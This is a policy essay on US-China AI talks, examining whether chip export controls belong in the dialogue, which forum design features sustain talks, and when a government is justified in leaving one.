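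So the meeting went ahead despite a hostile step three days earlier on the most sensitive subject in the rivalry. This is some evidence that the leaders had protected their contacts from the chip dispute. But each had other reasons to meet. Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and would have spoiled it by snubbing one of them. Trump had just lost the midterm elections and wanted China to buy more from American farmers, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

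China may also have expected a move like this, which would have made it easier to absorb. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump often takes punitive steps on technology before meeting Xi.

The Shenzhen meeting is a poor test of the AI dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced the dialogue's expert round that month, and nobody has publicly connected this silence with the chip rule. But if Beijing wanted to show displeasure without giving up much, its past behaviour suggests it would have started with the expert talks.

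The AI talks are also closely tied to the trade dispute. According to China Daily, the September exchange took place during economic and trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American voice on the dialogue, and his department wrote the new chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Reuters. One advantage is that the person who promises restraint can see what restrictions are coming. But the Chinese delegation has to discuss shared dangers with the department that is trying to cut off China's computing power.

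### Should the AI talks cover chips?

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want export controls kept out of the AI talks. If the two are separate, a new control does not automatically stop a conversation about biological weapons. American politicians who favour strict controls can support the safety talks without fearing a concession. The delegations can consist of people who understand model testing, and they are less likely to spend their time on trade complaints the way they did in Geneva in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose offering China better chips in return for limits on its open models. Chris McGuire, who wants much tighter controls, agrees that even escalating the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

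That last claim is true only if Beijing accepts it, because China can link the issues whether or not the Americans have ruled that out. Keeping them separate suits the side imposing the controls, but China may see it as a request to help with American worries while its own are ignored. After the November rule, China's foreign ministry said through Xinhua that such measures run counter to the two sides' common understandings.

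The separation also gets harder as the talks become more ambitious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the United States and China would have to do to stop the most dangerous AI development. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². To verify this, they would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and allow more than 16 top-end chips (the equivalent of Nvidia's H100) in one place only if inspectors could monitor them. Members would also keep controlling exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. To negotiate such an agreement, they would have to discuss who has how many chips.

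Beijing apparently wants the American chips that Washington is least willing to let it buy, so how much it would concede for access depends on the chip. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best model they may buy, because they are building up their own supply. Yet Reuters reports that data centres used by Chinese AI companies had received billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

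MacCarthy and Schonander have the better argument for the present dialogue, because its job is to compare tests and define incidents, and neither requires an agreement on chips. But Beijing needs somewhere else to raise its complaint, and the Board of Trade is unsuitable because it handles non-sensitive goods. In August 2023, the two commerce ministries set up an exchange on export control enforcement to explain rules, not negotiate them. That October, Reuters reported that American officials had told Beijing to expect an update to the chip rules before it appeared. Such a warning makes a restriction less insulting without weakening it, though it also gives buyers time to stock up. If the governments later want binding limits on AI development, they will have to bring chips into the talks.

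### Which design features help

People who design forums recommend a permanent mandate, a fixed calendar, technical staff, a narrow agenda and a secretariat. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others, but all of it is weak, because there are perhaps a dozen cases and governments tend to give the best arrangements to subjects they already agree on.

A permanent mandate protects a forum with many members. The UN cyber talks outlasted the invasion of Ukraine partly because Russia's critics could not end them by walking out. A permanent mandate does much less for two-country talks, where either side can stop the meetings by refusing to attend. In 2022 Beijing cancelled meetings under the US-China maritime safety agreement, even though the agreement had been in force since 1998.

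Fixed dates have a similar record. American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting every year through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. But the US-China dialogue on cybercrime, which was supposed to meet twice a year from 2015, met only three times before the American president changed. Its successor met once, in October 2017. A fixed date makes a cancellation visible, which may embarrass the government responsible. It also helps if both governments agree on the date. In September 2026 the White House promised the next AI exchange "by" November and the Chinese government "in" November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, and neither named a day.

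Technical staff make meetings more useful and can keep a channel working when politicians have stopped talking, but they cannot resist a government order. FIRST is one of the most technical forums, yet sanctions law still forced Huawei out.

A narrow agenda helps if both sides want what is on it. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, but kept giving notice of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Neither side wants the other to mistake a test for an attack. The US-China maritime talks were just as narrow, but China cancelled them because it thought they mainly benefited the Americans. Godek and Elmgren also advised giving each side something it values, and the cases support that part of their advice most.

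There is evidence that a permanent staff helps keep a forum alive. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had people on duty around the clock to handle missile notifications, so the cyber link that ran through them survived the dispute over Crimea and was still available in 2016. Neither government has announced a secretariat for the US-China AI dialogue. Even two officials in each capital, with a shared list of definitions and unfinished business, would make the dialogue easier to restart after a break.

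In an Associated Press report republished by ABC News, Wang Zichen saw working-level contacts as an effort to make US-China stability more durable. They may eventually do so, but so far the leaders' meetings have been more durable. Those meetings are a weak foundation for stability. Ng reports that Trump said in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Trump will leave office by January 2029.

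### The case for leaving

Some critics think having no forum would be better than having a misleading one. Harding (2026) argues in *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the United States should define stability as the absence of Chinese coercion, not merely as continued dialogue between leaders. He thinks a relationship that restrains American responses while Chinese pressure continues would suit Beijing.

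Harding mostly cites actions that talks may have prevented or delayed. When he wrote in September 2026, a White House review was still holding up more than $14 billion in arms for Taiwan. In July Trump had released intelligence that China had obtained the data of 220 million American voters, but two months later the administration had announced no penalty. It also seemed reluctant to punish Chinese institutions for supporting Iran. Harding does not prove that the summits caused this restraint, but a president expecting a guest has an obvious reason to put off such decisions.

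Washington imposed its November 2026 chip rule in the run-up to a summit, which suggests that talks don't always lead governments to postpone such measures. But the rule came very late, as the Commerce Department had promised in early 2025 to replace an older one. Reuters connects the final decision to reports about smuggling and a scandal at Nvidia, and does not say that diplomacy caused the delay. A legislature could guard against delays caused by diplomacy by asking officials to list, after each round of talks, the measures they had postponed because of it.

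An agreement can also replace action by making a problem seem settled. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. A defence official who wants money for safeguards may now hear that the presidents have dealt with the matter. The remedy is to ask what each military has changed, and to treat the understanding as a statement of intent until somebody can answer.

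A related charge is that talks give governments cover to keep racing. Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the logic of a race reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". Governments can then cite these declarations when citizens ask what they are doing about the danger. This fairly describes several AI summits, but it is a reason to demand more from them, because the race would continue if the meetings stopped. Such cover is dangerous mainly when it persuades one side to slow down while the other does not, and there is little sign that the US-China dialogue has slowed either country.

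That could change if the two governments moved on to making promises. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Abiri thinks leads in AI are brief, and reports that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A rival that promised to slow down but secretly sped up might therefore gain only a few months. But Scher and colleagues also warn that AI may soon speed up AI research, in which case a few months could be decisive. A government that slows down because of a promise should therefore expect evidence of compliance within weeks or months rather than wait for an annual meeting.

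Talks can also make a government look more respectable than it deserves. According to Harding, almost immediately after the Beijing summit in May, China detained Min Zin, an American researcher attending an academic conference at the Chinese government's invitation. In August the State Department declared the detention wrongful. The United States can respond by withholding ceremonies and joint statements while its officials keep discussing practical matters. Private experts' main concern is that they could be detained themselves, so their organisers can move the next meeting to Singapore or Geneva.

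The fear that talks leak knowledge applies to both sides. The former officials Chow quotes value the AI dialogue because it lets Washington learn about China's weaknesses, and China can hope to learn about America's. Governments can reduce the risk by comparing published tests and keeping their most dangerous methods at home, but this is harder under a binding agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could expose sensitive information, and accept this because they think an unrestrained race would be worse.

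All these answers assume that rivals can cooperate without liking each other. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) argues that a shared fear may be enough, and points to a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on the oceans that states agreed on in the past few years. Neither required a great power to give up something it thought it needed to win a race. The examples are therefore better evidence for staying in talks about common dangers than for relying on those talks to produce restraint.

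### When leaving is justified

A government has good reason to leave when it has restrained itself because of the forum, has evidence that its rival has not, and has presented that evidence to the rival without getting a credible answer. Staying would then reward cheating. The threat of retaliation sustains a bargain in the repeated game, but it has little force if a government never carries it out.

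A government may also leave if the forum regularly delays measures the country needs to protect itself, or if the rival uses what it learns there to attack. In both cases the government should first try a smaller change. It can announce that sanctions will proceed whatever the meeting schedule, or stop discussing the subject that gives the rival useful information. The smaller change has failed if officials still postpone sanctions or the rival refuses to discuss anything else.

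A government should not leave a forum because its rival has behaved badly in an unrelated dispute, unless the rival values the talks enough that losing them might change its conduct, which seems to be rare. Slow progress alone is not a sufficient reason either, since the scientists who discussed missile defence at Pugwash waited eight years for a treaty. It matters more when officials credit the meetings with restraint that nobody can observe.

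A government that leaves a dialogue should still keep the incident channel open. The channel doesn't require either side to show restraint, and callers reveal only what they choose to. The United States therefore acted defensibly in 2022 when it ended regular talks with Russia on ransomware but kept the risk reduction centres open. China's cancellation of maritime safety meetings that August is much harder to defend, because the meetings were about preventing collisions and ships and aircraft were still encountering each other off its coast.

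A government that leaves a forum can also make it easier to return. It can say which act caused the break and what would end it, set a date for reviewing the decision, and name an official the other side can still contact. After a visit of less than a day caused a break in 2022, China and the United States took 25 months to restore contact between their commanders.
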